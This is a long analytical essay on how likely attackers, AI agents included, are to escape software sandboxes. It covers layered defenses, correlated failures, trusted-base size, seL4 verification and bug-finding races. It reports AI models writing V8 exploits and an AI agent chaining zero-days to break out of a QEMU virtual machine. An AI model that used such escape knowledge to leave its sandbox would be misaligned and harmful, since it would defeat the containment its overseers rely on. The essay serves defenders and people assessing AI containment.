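The trend is unclear because the count for phones was 17 in 2023, so the 2025 count may just be a return to normal. Researchers also recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in the past, when they sometimes found only one bug from a chain. This would raise the count even if attackers hadn't changed. The figures are counts of vulnerabilities, not chains, so they don't give an average chain length.

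Some attackers needed fewer bugs, or only one, because they accepted less access. Someone who wants to read the messages in one app may not need to get through the layers that protect the rest of the phone.

Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening works, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding what they do.

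Mozilla says that browser makers aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would hesitate to waste one, but that they never expected to eliminate exploits. If all bugs are equally hard to find, going from two bugs to three raises the average cost of a chain by half. That deters attackers when each bug takes months of an expert's time. But if AI cuts the cost of finding each bug to a tenth, the three-bug chain costs only 15% of what the two-bug chain used to.

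A layer can also stop one generation of attackers and then fail against the next. ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, has 41 tasks based on patched bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8 has its own small sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's objects. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that every model they tested could reach or trigger the bugs, but only Claude Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress inside this inner sandbox. Only Claude Mythos Preview reliably escaped it, doing so in more than half the tasks.

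Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 tasks. None of the other models did so in the standard setup, though one on the public leaderboard managed it twice with custom software. The models were given the bug and its patch, so they didn't have to find the bug themselves. An attacker who controls V8 is also still inside the browser's outer sandbox. But the inner sandbox stopped nearly every attack by the other models and only about half of Mythos Preview's, and an attacker with several V8 bugs to choose from would probably do better.

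### Do layers fail independently?

The product rule holds only if layers fail independently. Reliability engineers have studied this assumption closely because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer runs all the versions at once. If two versions each fail independently once in 1,000 uses, they will fail together once in a million uses.

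Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that separate teams aren't enough to guarantee this. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and the hard ones tend to defeat everybody. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. For any one input, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

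P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule predicts the squared average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard, so the product rule almost always makes the system look safer than it is.

The difficulty of getting through a sandbox's layers can vary with the attacker. Suppose a strong attacker gets through any layer 90% of the time, a weak one gets through 10% of the time, and the owner is equally likely to face either. The average is 50%, so the product rule, which multiplies the averages, gives a 25% chance of getting through two layers. The true figure is the average of 81% and 1%, which is 41%. The 16-percentage-point difference equals the variance in the success probability across attackers. If the first layer fails, the attacker is 90% likely to be strong, which raises the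 chance that the second layer fails from 50% to 82%. With ten layers, the product rule gives 0.1%, while the true figure is 17%.

The error can be even larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a made-up example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures and a typical program fails on 0.58% of them all. Under the product rule, two programs would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but they do so on 0.37%, about 110 times as often.

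*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more random tests.

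Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Even the student with the most experience in this kind of programming shared several mistakes with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may be better at catching one person's unusual slips than mistakes that many people make. If so, the bugs that remain in heavily tested layers are especially likely to be shared.

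Knight and Leveson still found that groups of three programs deciding by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs. The experiment tested short programs, at most about 1,000 lines long, on random inputs. A deliberate attacker would look for inputs on which many versions fail, so independence is probably an even worse assumption for security.

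### Layers that differ on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions that teams build in deliberately different ways, for example in different programming languages. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. The first gets through layer A 90% of the time and layer B 10% of the time, and the second does the reverse. Each layer still fails half the time on average, but an attack of either kind gets through both only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for independent layers and 41% for layers with the same weaknesses.

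The two layers that are best individually may therefore not be the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, recommend making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. But a layer that is very different from the others can still be a poor choice if it fails too often for the difference to compensate.

An owner also can't assume that the covariance is negative. In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify that assumption for a real system. Littlewood and Miller found a negative correlation in one contrived experiment, in which researchers had planted the errors. The correlation in Knight and Leveson's data was positive.

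Different designs also do less to offset an attacker's general ability. An attacker who knows only about kernels may get stuck at a layer that depends on something else, but a more intelligent attacker may be better at everything, which raises its chance at every layer. This general advantage produced the 41% in the example with strong and weak attackers.

Building different layers used to be expensive because people had to write each one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting again with many versions of the same program. This could help sandbox builders too, but if the same model writes every version, it may well repeat the same mistakes in all of them.

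### Flaws underneath every layer

Sometimes a single bug defeats several layers at once. Two containers, one inside the other, look like two layers, but if both depend on the same kernel, one kernel bug may get a program out of both. Virtual machines with separate kernels may still share a hypervisor and a processor. In the model, such a common flaw exists and is within the attacker's reach with some probability c, and the chance of escape becomes

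c + (1 − c) × p^k

With c at 1% and p at 5%, the chance of escape is 6.0% with one layer, 1.25% with two and 1.01% with three. Adding layers can never bring it below 1%. By the third layer, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common flaw, so the owner would gain more by making the shared part safer than by adding a fourth layer.

Littlewood and Strigini show how much this matters with an example of several servers that do the same job. If an attacker has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each of N servers, breaking into all of them takes N times as much effort as breaking into one. But if the attacker finds a defect that opens every server, breaking into the rest takes almost no extra effort.

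Recent browser attacks have targeted the layers beneath the sandbox. All the 2025 browser sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined relied on the device's particular operating system or hardware, such as the Android system that runs apps or the software that controls a phone's graphics chip. None used a flaw in the browser's sandbox that would work on every device. Attackers often still needed other bugs to get through the remaining layers. One chain combined a bug in Chrome's page-rendering process, one in a graphics library and one in a kernel driver. But a browser maker can't fix the flaws beneath the browser on its own, because they are in other companies' products.

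A backstop can also be weaker than it looks. The virtual machine software Firecracker runs with a filter that limits the requests it can make to the host's kernel, to contain an attacker who takes it over. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) points out that the filter allows a kernel feature that can carry out operations the filter is supposed to block. The post doesn't describe a full escape, since an attacker would first have to break out of the virtual machine, but it concludes that the filter is an ineffective backstop despite blocking many requests. Counting this filter as an independent layer with a low p would make the sandbox look much safer than it is.

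### When the attacker has few tries

So far, the attacker has been free to fail as often as it likes. Now suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker shut out with probability d. As with the agents that crashed their own sandboxes, the chance of eventual success is

p/(p + d)

When d is 1%, an attacker who succeeds on 0.1% of tries gets through about 9% of the time, and one who succeeds on 10% of tries gets through about 91% of the time.

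Detection also makes extra layers more useful. An attacker that can confirm each step still solves the layers one by one, but it must also avoid being shut out at every layer, so the probabilities of getting past each layer multiply. The table assumes that d is 1% at each layer and that every layer has a usable bug.

| Success per try | One monitored layer | Three monitored layers |
|---|---|---|
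| 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 75.1% |

Three monitored layers nearly always stop the weakest attacker but stop the strongest only a quarter of the time. Without monitoring, even the weakest would eventually get through all three. A stronger attacker may also be harder to notice, which lowers d. If it can practice on a copy of the sandbox, where failures have no consequences, it can start the real attempt with a much higher p.

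Lohn and Jackson published a similar calculation for phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into letting them in. Phishing works by persuasion, which the escape curve leaves out, but the arithmetic is the same kind. An attacker who sends N messages succeeds if at least one person clicks and nobody, human or machine, reports any of them:

P(success) = [1 − (1 − click rate)^N] × (1 − alert rate)^N

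As the number of messages N grows, the chance that someone clicks rises and the chance of staying undetected falls, so the attacker does best with an intermediate number. In the paper's baseline, each message has a 3% chance of getting a click and about a 2.5% chance of raising an alert. The best choice is 26 messages, which gives the attacker a 28% chance of success. With 100 messages, the chance of a click is 95%, but the attacker stays undetected so rarely that the overall chance of success is 8%.

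Lohn and Jackson then consider an AI that writes as convincingly as a person who tailors each message to its target. The click rate rises to 30% and people report fewer messages. The best number of messages to send drops to nine, and the chance of success rises to 84%. If automated detection also improves enough to catch 25% of messages, the best number drops to two and the chance of success falls back to 28%.

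These attackers send all their messages regardless of what happens. If the baseline attacker could wait after each message and stop at the first click, its chance would be about 54% instead of 28%, assuming any alert comes right away. Feedback helps here too, because the attacker can stop taking risks once it has succeeded.

Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt in practice, so a reliable exploit is much more useful than one that works occasionally. For one of the V8 bugs, the publicly known exploits depended partly on chance, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Locking an attacker out after a failed attempt gives little protection against an exploit that reliable.

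## Can a small or formally verified trusted base cap the risk for every attacker?

Stacked layers limit the risk from every attacker only if at least one layer may have no usable bug. The two main ways to make this more likely are to keep a layer's trusted base small, which leaves fewer places for a bug, and to prove mathematically that its code does what it should.

### Fewer lines, fewer bugs

Suppose usable bugs occur in code at a steady average rate, like misprints in a book. A trusted base with L lines and d usable bugs per line then has N = d × L of them on average. If the number follows a Poisson distribution, as in the escape-curve formula, the chance of having none is exp(−N). The limiting escape probability is therefore

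1 − exp(−d × L)

No attacker can do better than this.

Trusted bases vary widely in size. The *Firecracker* paper puts QEMU, which simulates the devices of a whole computer, at more than 1.4 million lines of code, and Firecracker, which simulates only a few devices, at about 50,000. A microkernel can be smaller still because it keeps only the most basic functions in the kernel and moves the rest, such as file systems and device drivers, into separate programs with limited rights. The seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly when Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described it in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009).

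Nobody has measured the density of bugs that allow an escape. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) uses 0.5 per thousand lines as the most optimistic estimate for bugs in general, which would mean about 13,000 in the 26 million lines Linux had at the time. Most of those would be useless to an attacker. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single automated search that confirmed 948 Linux vulnerabilities, each of which would let a program already running on the system take full control of it. That is about one per 27,000 lines at the kernel's 2018 size, and the kernel has grown since. These bugs threaten containers, which share the host's kernel, much more directly than virtual machines, so the density of usable bugs in a virtual machine's trusted base could be far lower.

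The table shows the highest escape probability that any attacker could reach at two illustrative densities.

| Trusted base | Lines | 1 usable bug per 100,000 lines | 1 usable bug per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEMU | 1,400,000 | over 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Firecracker | 50,000 | 39.3% | 4.9% |
| Microkernel | 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Removing code hardly lowers the limit while the base still has many bugs. At the higher density, halving QEMU would leave it with seven usable bugs on average, and a perfect attacker would still escape 99.9% of the time. Once N is well below 1, halving the code roughly halves the limit. To lower the limit to 1%, an owner would need a base of about 1,000 lines at the higher density or 10,000 at the lower one.

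Bug density isn't constant. In the OpenBSD study, reported vulnerabilities per line of new code varied widely between releases. Firecracker is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, so it may have fewer bugs per line than QEMU as well as fewer lines. The table also compares programs that do different jobs. A sandbox built on a microkernel still needs drivers and other services, and the small kernel helps only if bugs in those don't break the sandbox.

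### How much would a microkernel have helped Linux?

Biggs and colleagues tried to measure that benefit. According to SensorsTechForum, they took every Linux kernel flaw that the CVE catalogue listed as critical in 2017 and judged what would have happened in each case if the operating system had used a microkernel. An attacker who takes over one kernel service in Linux controls the whole system, but in a microkernel design the attacker gets only what that service can reach.

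Biggs and colleagues concluded that a microkernel would have completely prevented 29% of the flaws, and that a verified one such as seL4 would have prevented 40%. By their estimates, the verified microkernel would have reduced another 17% to low severity and 39% to a level between low and critical, leaving 4% critical.

The effect on a sandbox depends on whether the weakened flaws still allow an escape. Suppose a Linux-based sandbox has three usable bugs on average, which limits the escape probability to 95%. If a verified microkernel removes 40% of them and the others still work, the limit falls only to 83%. If only the 4% that stay critical still work, it falls to 11%. The 11% figure is too optimistic for many sandboxes. For example, an attacker who controls only the network driver may be able to send data anywhere, which could be all they want.

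The study also compares a real system with a hypothetical one. Heiser helped create seL4, and someone else might have judged some of the flaws differently. The percentages are best read as evidence that an operating system's structure matters a great deal, not as precise estimates.

A small kernel isn't enough by itself, either. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that a typical monolithic kernel like Linux has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel, but points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems based on microkernels.

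### An AI agent against QEMU and Firecracker

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes a trial that gives some direct evidence about the effect of the trusted base's size. A researcher at the security company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a QEMU virtual machine and read a file on the host. After each success, the researcher patched the machine and let the agent try again.

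| State of the machine | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As the researcher normally ran it | One publicly known kernel flaw | Host froze, counted as an escape |
| Host kernel updated | Two flaws with fixes that had not reached the researcher's version of Linux | Escape |
| QEMU and its networking library rebuilt from the latest source | Three zero-days and one known kernel flaw | Escape |

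In the first result, the agent froze the host but did not completely escape. It had spent about an hour before trying an exploit it wrote itself for a recently disclosed flaw. The researcher had no doubt that the exploit would have worked after more revision. *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, in Linux Pro Magazine, reports that the flaw was 16 years old. It was in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, so the developers of QEMU and Firecracker could not have removed it from their own code.

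The third escape is the most impressive because it took a chain of four flaws, three of them previously unknown. The agent worked for about 12 hours and abandoned several approaches that failed. But Linux's developers had already fixed one of the four flaws, and the researcher's kernel lacked the fix. The chain would have failed on the newest kernel, although the agent might have found a replacement.

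The agent also found four flaws that it didn't use in the final chain. One was in code for displaying the virtual machine's screen. The agent couldn't reach that code because the researcher had turned the display off. In the size argument, L should therefore count only the lines that the confined program can influence, and an owner can reduce L by switching off features without rewriting any code.

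The trial used one machine running an old version of Linux with its protections against processor flaws turned off. The missing protections probably didn't decide the result, because the agent tried to exploit their absence and found the method too unreliable. The researcher started the agent on the host and gave it a login to the virtual machine, so that a crash inside the virtual machine wouldn't end the run. This made cheating possible, though the researcher could check the final exploit for it. When the host froze, the researcher restarted it by hand. An attacker in a monitored data center would be much less likely to get another chance.

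The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker. The researcher thought it might have succeeded with more time, but called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". This fits the size argument, but a single failed search is only weak evidence that no escape existed. Even in this trial, the agent froze the host several layers down by exploiting flaws in the Linux kernel.

### The kernel under the sandbox

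A larger test of Firecracker began on August 18, when the cloud company Vercel (2026) opened a two-week challenge that offered up to $50,000 per report, and up to $1 million in total, for breaking its sandbox. Vercel runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker virtual machine, and it treats the virtual machine, not the container, as the security boundary. A flaw found in the code counted only if it was demonstrated live. Before the challenge, Vercel's chief technology officer had tested the sandbox with an AI model that had no safeguards, and the model did not escape.

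Yibelo's *PwnEscape* describes how a team at the security firm pwn.ai found a serious flaw within three days of starting work on Vercel's sandbox. People directed the search, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. Vercel's final tally listed the flaw as the only critical finding. The team had seen no mistakes in Vercel's configuration of the sandbox and considered it better protected than the industry norm.

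Vercel's chief executive confirmed the flaw on October 3. It first appeared to be in KVM, and Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) described it that way and reported a $50,000 payout. Yibelo's account later placed it in the host kernel's networking code, outside the hypervisor. A virtual machine needs the host to deliver its network traffic, so the confined program could influence that code too.

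The researchers demonstrated only part of the attack on Vercel's live service. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Vercel confirmed that code in a virtual machine could read the host's memory. Yibelo crashed a host and gained full control of one only on lab machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files, secrets or application data. Reading the host's memory counts as an escape under the definition used here, though a lesser one than taking control of the host.

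In November, researchers used the same flaw to break out of Firecracker, as iTnews reports in *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. OpenNET (2026), a Russian news site, adds that their technique runs code on the host with full administrator rights.

This shows that Firecracker's 50,000 lines are only part of the trusted base, not that they contain a usable bug. As a guess, suppose a program in the virtual machine can also influence a million lines of the host's kernel. At one usable bug per million lines, the limiting escape probability is 65%, compared with 4.9% for Firecracker alone. Halving Firecracker's code would barely change this limit, but removing half of the reachable kernel code would lower it to about 42%.

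The trusted base of a Firecracker sandbox has other parts that are easy to overlook:

- **KVM.** In November, The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reported on another flaw, which let researchers read 127 GB of memory on a host belonging to the cloud company DigitalOcean. It affects AMD computers that let customers run virtual machines inside their virtual machines.
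- **The setup program.** Firecracker uses a separate program, with full administrator rights, to prepare the restrictions around each virtual machine. antiTree describes a security flaw in it that affected one type of processor and that Firecracker's developers fixed in 2026.
- **The network filter.** Vercel's firewall runs on the host and decides where a confined program may send data. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that the security startup AIR found a way for an agent to get data past it without breaking out of the virtual machine.

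To use the size argument, an owner therefore has to list everything a confined program can reach. Anything missing from the list makes the limit look lower than it is.

### What the seL4 proof establishes

A mathematical proof can replace the guess about bug density for the code it covers. In 2009, seL4 became the first general-purpose operating system kernel with a proof that its code was correct.

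Klein and colleagues began with an abstract specification, which describes what the kernel should do in response to each request but not how. They then wrote a more detailed version that includes the data structures and algorithms. Finally, they translated the kernel's C code into the same logical language so they could reason about it mathematically.

The proof shows that the C code can do only what the detailed version allows, and that the detailed version can do only what the abstract specification allows. A computer program checked each step. The proof covers every possible input, so it doesn't matter how cleverly an attacker chooses one. It also excludes whole types of mistake, such as writing past the end of a buffer, because they would make the code do things the specification doesn't allow.

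Correct code can still be insecure if the specification permits something dangerous. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues therefore went on to prove, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), that a program can change only the data its access rights allow, provided the owner sets up those rights suitably. In *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a corresponding result about what a program can read, but it doesn't cover signals sent through timing, such as the changes in load that Lampson worried about in 1973.

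The original proof covered the kernel's C code, so it also depended on the compiler translating that code correctly into machine code. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed most of this dependence with a tool that compares the compiled kernel with the C code and proves that the two match. If a compiler bug changes what the kernel does, the comparison fails.

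The 2009 proof assumed without proof that the kernel's startup code, its assembly code, and some of the instructions that manage the processor's memory caches were correct, and that the hardware works as described. The proofs apply to particular versions and configurations of the kernel, so an owner who changes the code or moves to a different type of processor may lose some of the guarantees.

The seL4 project also shows that small size is no substitute for proof. Testing and early use found 16 defects in the kernel, which had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and Klein and colleagues found another 144 during verification. Testing and early use had therefore missed 90% of the known defects. Many of them may have been harmless, but an owner who relied on the tests would have greatly underestimated how many there were.

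Proofs of this kind used to be far too expensive for most software. In *microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), Heiser estimates that the original seL4 verification took about 12 person-years. Figures of around 20 person-years also include work on general tools. He estimates that a verified kernel costs two to three times as much as a similar one developed in the usual way, and that verification effort grows with the square of code size.

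If that is right, a proof for 50,000 lines would take about 300 person-years, 25 times as much work as one for 10,000 lines. A proof for Linux, at 26 million lines, would take about 80 million person-years. A smaller trusted base therefore has fewer bugs to begin with and takes much less work to verify.

### Failures outside the proof

Verified software does fail, and the failures tend to come from whatever the proof left out. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems designed to keep several computers in agreement, each with a machine-checked proof. Testing and code review revealed 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give users wrong answers.

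None of the 16 bugs was in the parts that the proofs covered. Most were in ordinary code that connects the verified parts to the network and disk, and others were in the specifications or verification tools. For example, a proof might assume that messages arrive in a certain form, while the connecting code sometimes delivers them in another.

These results are good evidence that proofs work, since the study found no mistakes in the verified logic, where such systems often go wrong. But the systems were new research prototypes, and their bugs were often at the edge of the verified code. A sandbox has an edge like this wherever a confined program sends a request to the outside, and an attacker will concentrate on it. Owners should therefore keep the unverified connecting code small and test it especially thoroughly.

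Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches. Kocher, Horn and colleagues showed in *Spectre Attacks* that a program can use these traces to infer the contents of memory it isn't allowed to read, even if the software has no bugs of the usual kind. A proof that models a processor only by the documented behavior of its instructions does not account for these traces.

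Spectre by itself lets a program read data but not change it. RowHammer corrupts data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells, which breaks the assumption that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Kim, Daly and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested (*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, 2014). An error in the right place could give a program access rights that seL4's proof rules out.

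Both discoveries came after the 2009 proof, which explicitly assumed correct hardware, so neither refutes the theorem. But an owner who had treated that assumption as practically certain would have been wrong.

### Removing a class of bug

Many newer proofs cover less than seL4's but apply to far more software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. By comparison, verifying seL4, a single small kernel, took a team of specialists years. Cost is now a much weaker objection to verification than it was in 2018.

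However, these proofs establish specific security properties, not that a library does everything correctly. One result shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a fixed size. This is much stronger than testing because it covers every input within the limit, but a longer input or two tasks running at once could still cause an error.

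Excluding one class of bug lowers N but doesn't bring it to zero. Suppose a sandbox has one usable bug on average, and 70% of such bugs are memory errors. Proving that the whole trusted base is free of memory errors reduces the average to 0.3, and the limiting escape probability falls from 63% to 26%. A sandbox that starts with ten usable bugs on average would still have three, and its limiting escape probability would fall only from just under 100% to 95%.

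The bugs that remain after a proof of memory safety can be as serious as the ones it rules out. A filter can check a certificate incorrectly without misusing memory. AIR got past Vercel's firewall by exploiting how the system handles certificates, so a proof of memory safety alone would probably not have prevented this. An attacker who can no longer use memory errors will also put more effort into other kinds of bug, so the risk at a given budget falls by less than the share of bugs removed might suggest.

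A proof that excludes every escape has to state what the confined program must never be able to do, and cover everything that could let it do so. The seL4 integrity theorem includes such a statement but covers only the kernel. If the owner gives a driver the right to write anywhere in memory, the sandbox is insecure even though the theorem still holds.

### How confident can an owner be?

If a proof shows that no escape is possible under certain assumptions, an attacker can escape only if at least one assumption is false. The limiting escape probability therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one is false. The table gives made-up values for a sandbox with a verified kernel.

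| What could go wrong | Probability |
|---|---|
| The specification allows an escape | 1% |
| Code outside the proof has a usable bug | 3% |
| The hardware behaves in an unexpected way that an attacker can use | 5% |
| The tools accept a false proof | 0.1% |

The sum, 9.1%, is an upper limit on the risk from any attacker. It holds even if the four problems are correlated, because the chance that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Without the proof, the owner would have to replace the 1% and 0.1% with an estimate for the kernel's own bugs. At an average of one usable bug per 100,000 lines, a 10,000-line kernel has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, which would bring the total to nearly 18%.

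In this example, more work on the kernel's proof could reduce the total risk by at most 1.1 percentage points. Over half of the risk comes from the hardware. The owner would do better to run the program on a separate computer with no secrets in its memory, since Spectre can only reveal what is there, or to choose memory that resists RowHammer. But the separate computer would need its own connection to the outside, and the code that handles that connection would become part of the trusted base.

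The numbers in such a table are judgments, and they are the weak point of the argument. An assumption may be false without the owner knowing it, or the proof may rely on an unwritten one. A 5% allowance for the hardware has to cover undiscovered effects. The history of Spectre and RowHammer suggests that this allowance shouldn't be tiny, at least for a program that can run arbitrary code on an ordinary processor.

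A sandbox's owner can therefore reasonably call it "bounded for any attacker" if they can list the whole trusted base, have a proof for most of it, and can defend a probability for each remaining assumption. The claim should include a numerical limit on the escape probability. A limit of a few percent may be defensible for a small verified system on carefully chosen hardware, but one in a million is not, because nobody has good grounds for being that sure about a modern processor.

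An ordinary QEMU virtual machine and a container that shares a Linux kernel both have trusted bases so large that the lowest justifiable cap on escape probability is close to 100%. Firecracker on a standard Linux host is better, but to justify a low cap, its owner would need strong evidence that confined programs can reach very little of the host's kernel. The flaw found in Vercel's challenge makes such limited reach hard to argue.

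## Can defenders remove the bugs before an attacker finds them?

Most sandboxes have a trusted base too large to prove correct, so their owners rely on finding and fixing bugs before anyone exploits them. How well this works depends on how much the attacker searches compared with how much the defenders have already searched.

### A head start

The gamma formula for the escape curve can take the defenders' work into account. Suppose they search one version of a sandbox with effort D, fix every bug they find and add no new ones. An attacker then searches with effort E, and the same bugs are easy for both sides. Each bug survives the defenders' search with probability (b/(b + D))^a, so the expected number left is

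N × (b/(b + D))^a

To survive both searches, a bug has to survive D + E units of effort in total. The attacker therefore finds this share of the bugs that the defenders left:

1 − ((b + D)/(b + D + E))^a

The product of these two expressions is M, the expected number of bugs the attacker finds. If one bug is enough, the chance of escape is 1 − exp(−M), as before. The table uses the earlier sandbox with three usable bugs on average, a = 0.3 and b = 1.

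| Attacker's effort | No defenders | Defenders' effort 100 | Defenders' effort 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 2.1% | 0.006% |
| 100 | 89% | 13% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 32% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 43% | 3.5% |
| No limit | 95% | 53% | 17% |

With 100 units of effort, the defenders cut the chance of escape for an attacker who puts in the same effort from 89% to 13%. The limit falls only from 95% to 53%, because the defenders mostly find the easy bugs. Lowering it to 5% would take about 780,000 units. If the bugs were all equally hard to find, and half of them still took the same time to find, 100 units would lower the limit to about 0.1%.

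Once the defenders have searched a lot, the share of remaining bugs that an attacker finds depends almost entirely on the ratio of E to D. In this example, an attacker who matches the defenders' effort finds 19% of those bugs, one with ten times their effort finds 51%, and one with a hundred times finds 75%.

Rescorla recounts an argument by Anderson and colleagues that a defender has to work much harder than a dedicated attacker to prevent even one break-in. In Anderson's example, a system has a million very rare bugs. Defenders who search it for a million hours find about a thousand of them, so an attacker still needs only about a thousand hours to find one of the rest.

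### Do both sides find the same bugs?

So far, the defenders have removed exactly the bugs the attacker would have found first. If the two sides search differently, the same amount of fixing gives less protection. In the next table, the defenders have again spent 100 units of effort on the same sandbox.

| Which bugs are easy for the attacker? | Attacker's effort 100 | No limit on effort |
|---|---|---|
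| The ones that are easy for the defenders | 13% | 53% |
| A selection unrelated to what the defenders find easy | 43% | 53% |
| The ones that are easy for the defenders, but a third of the pool is invisible to the defenders | 57% | 78% |

In the second row, the defenders still remove three quarters of the bugs, but the remaining quarter is no harder than average for this attacker to find. In the third row, the attacker has more reach than the defenders, which also raises the limit.

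Evidence about overlap comes from rediscovery, when someone independently finds a vulnerability that another person already knows about. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, using records from a private group of exploit developers it calls BUSBY. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over all 14 years. At a steady 5.76% a year, outsiders would need about 12 years to find half of an attacker's stockpile.

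Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different bugs than people who publish their finds, and use different methods. For example, fuzzing often finds different bugs than reading the code does. They note that a low rediscovery rate could mean that vulnerabilities are dense or that they are very hard to find.

They estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate would mean losing about 13% of the stockpile each year, more than their figure of 5.76%. That figure is a median over one-year periods that varied widely, which may explain some of the gap. Brown, of the security firm Exodus, told Motherboard that the average lifetime was closer to one year (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

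Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it shows only how often vulnerabilities become public, so it misses any attacker who found one of the same bugs and kept quiet. That omission matters a lot to a government deciding whether to keep a bug secret, but less here, because defenders can only fix the bugs they know about.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. It counted how many serious vulnerabilities in four open-source projects had been reported by at least two independent parties.

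| Software | Share found more than once |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 3.4% |
| All four | 12.7% |

These figures are revised. The paper's first version put Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher, partly because it counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing system. The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates among 57 vulnerabilities. Ozment earlier found a rate of just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

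Herr and colleagues' method misses some rediscoveries because people have little reason to report a bug once it is public. But it also compares finders who are unusually likely to find the same bugs, since they all reported to the same companies, often used similar tools, and in some cases included Google's automated fuzzing system. The RAND data are more relevant to a sandbox's owner because they compare bugs found in secret with bugs that became public, although the searches they describe ended a decade ago.

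AI tools may be increasing the overlap. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a discussion on an open-source security mailing list, several maintainers described a rise in duplicate reports. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same issues before their fixes became public. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) said the Linux kernel's developers were getting duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that maybe a third of the project's valid security bugs were reported more than once. But someone who had sent about a dozen reports to one major project said nobody had called any of them a duplicate.

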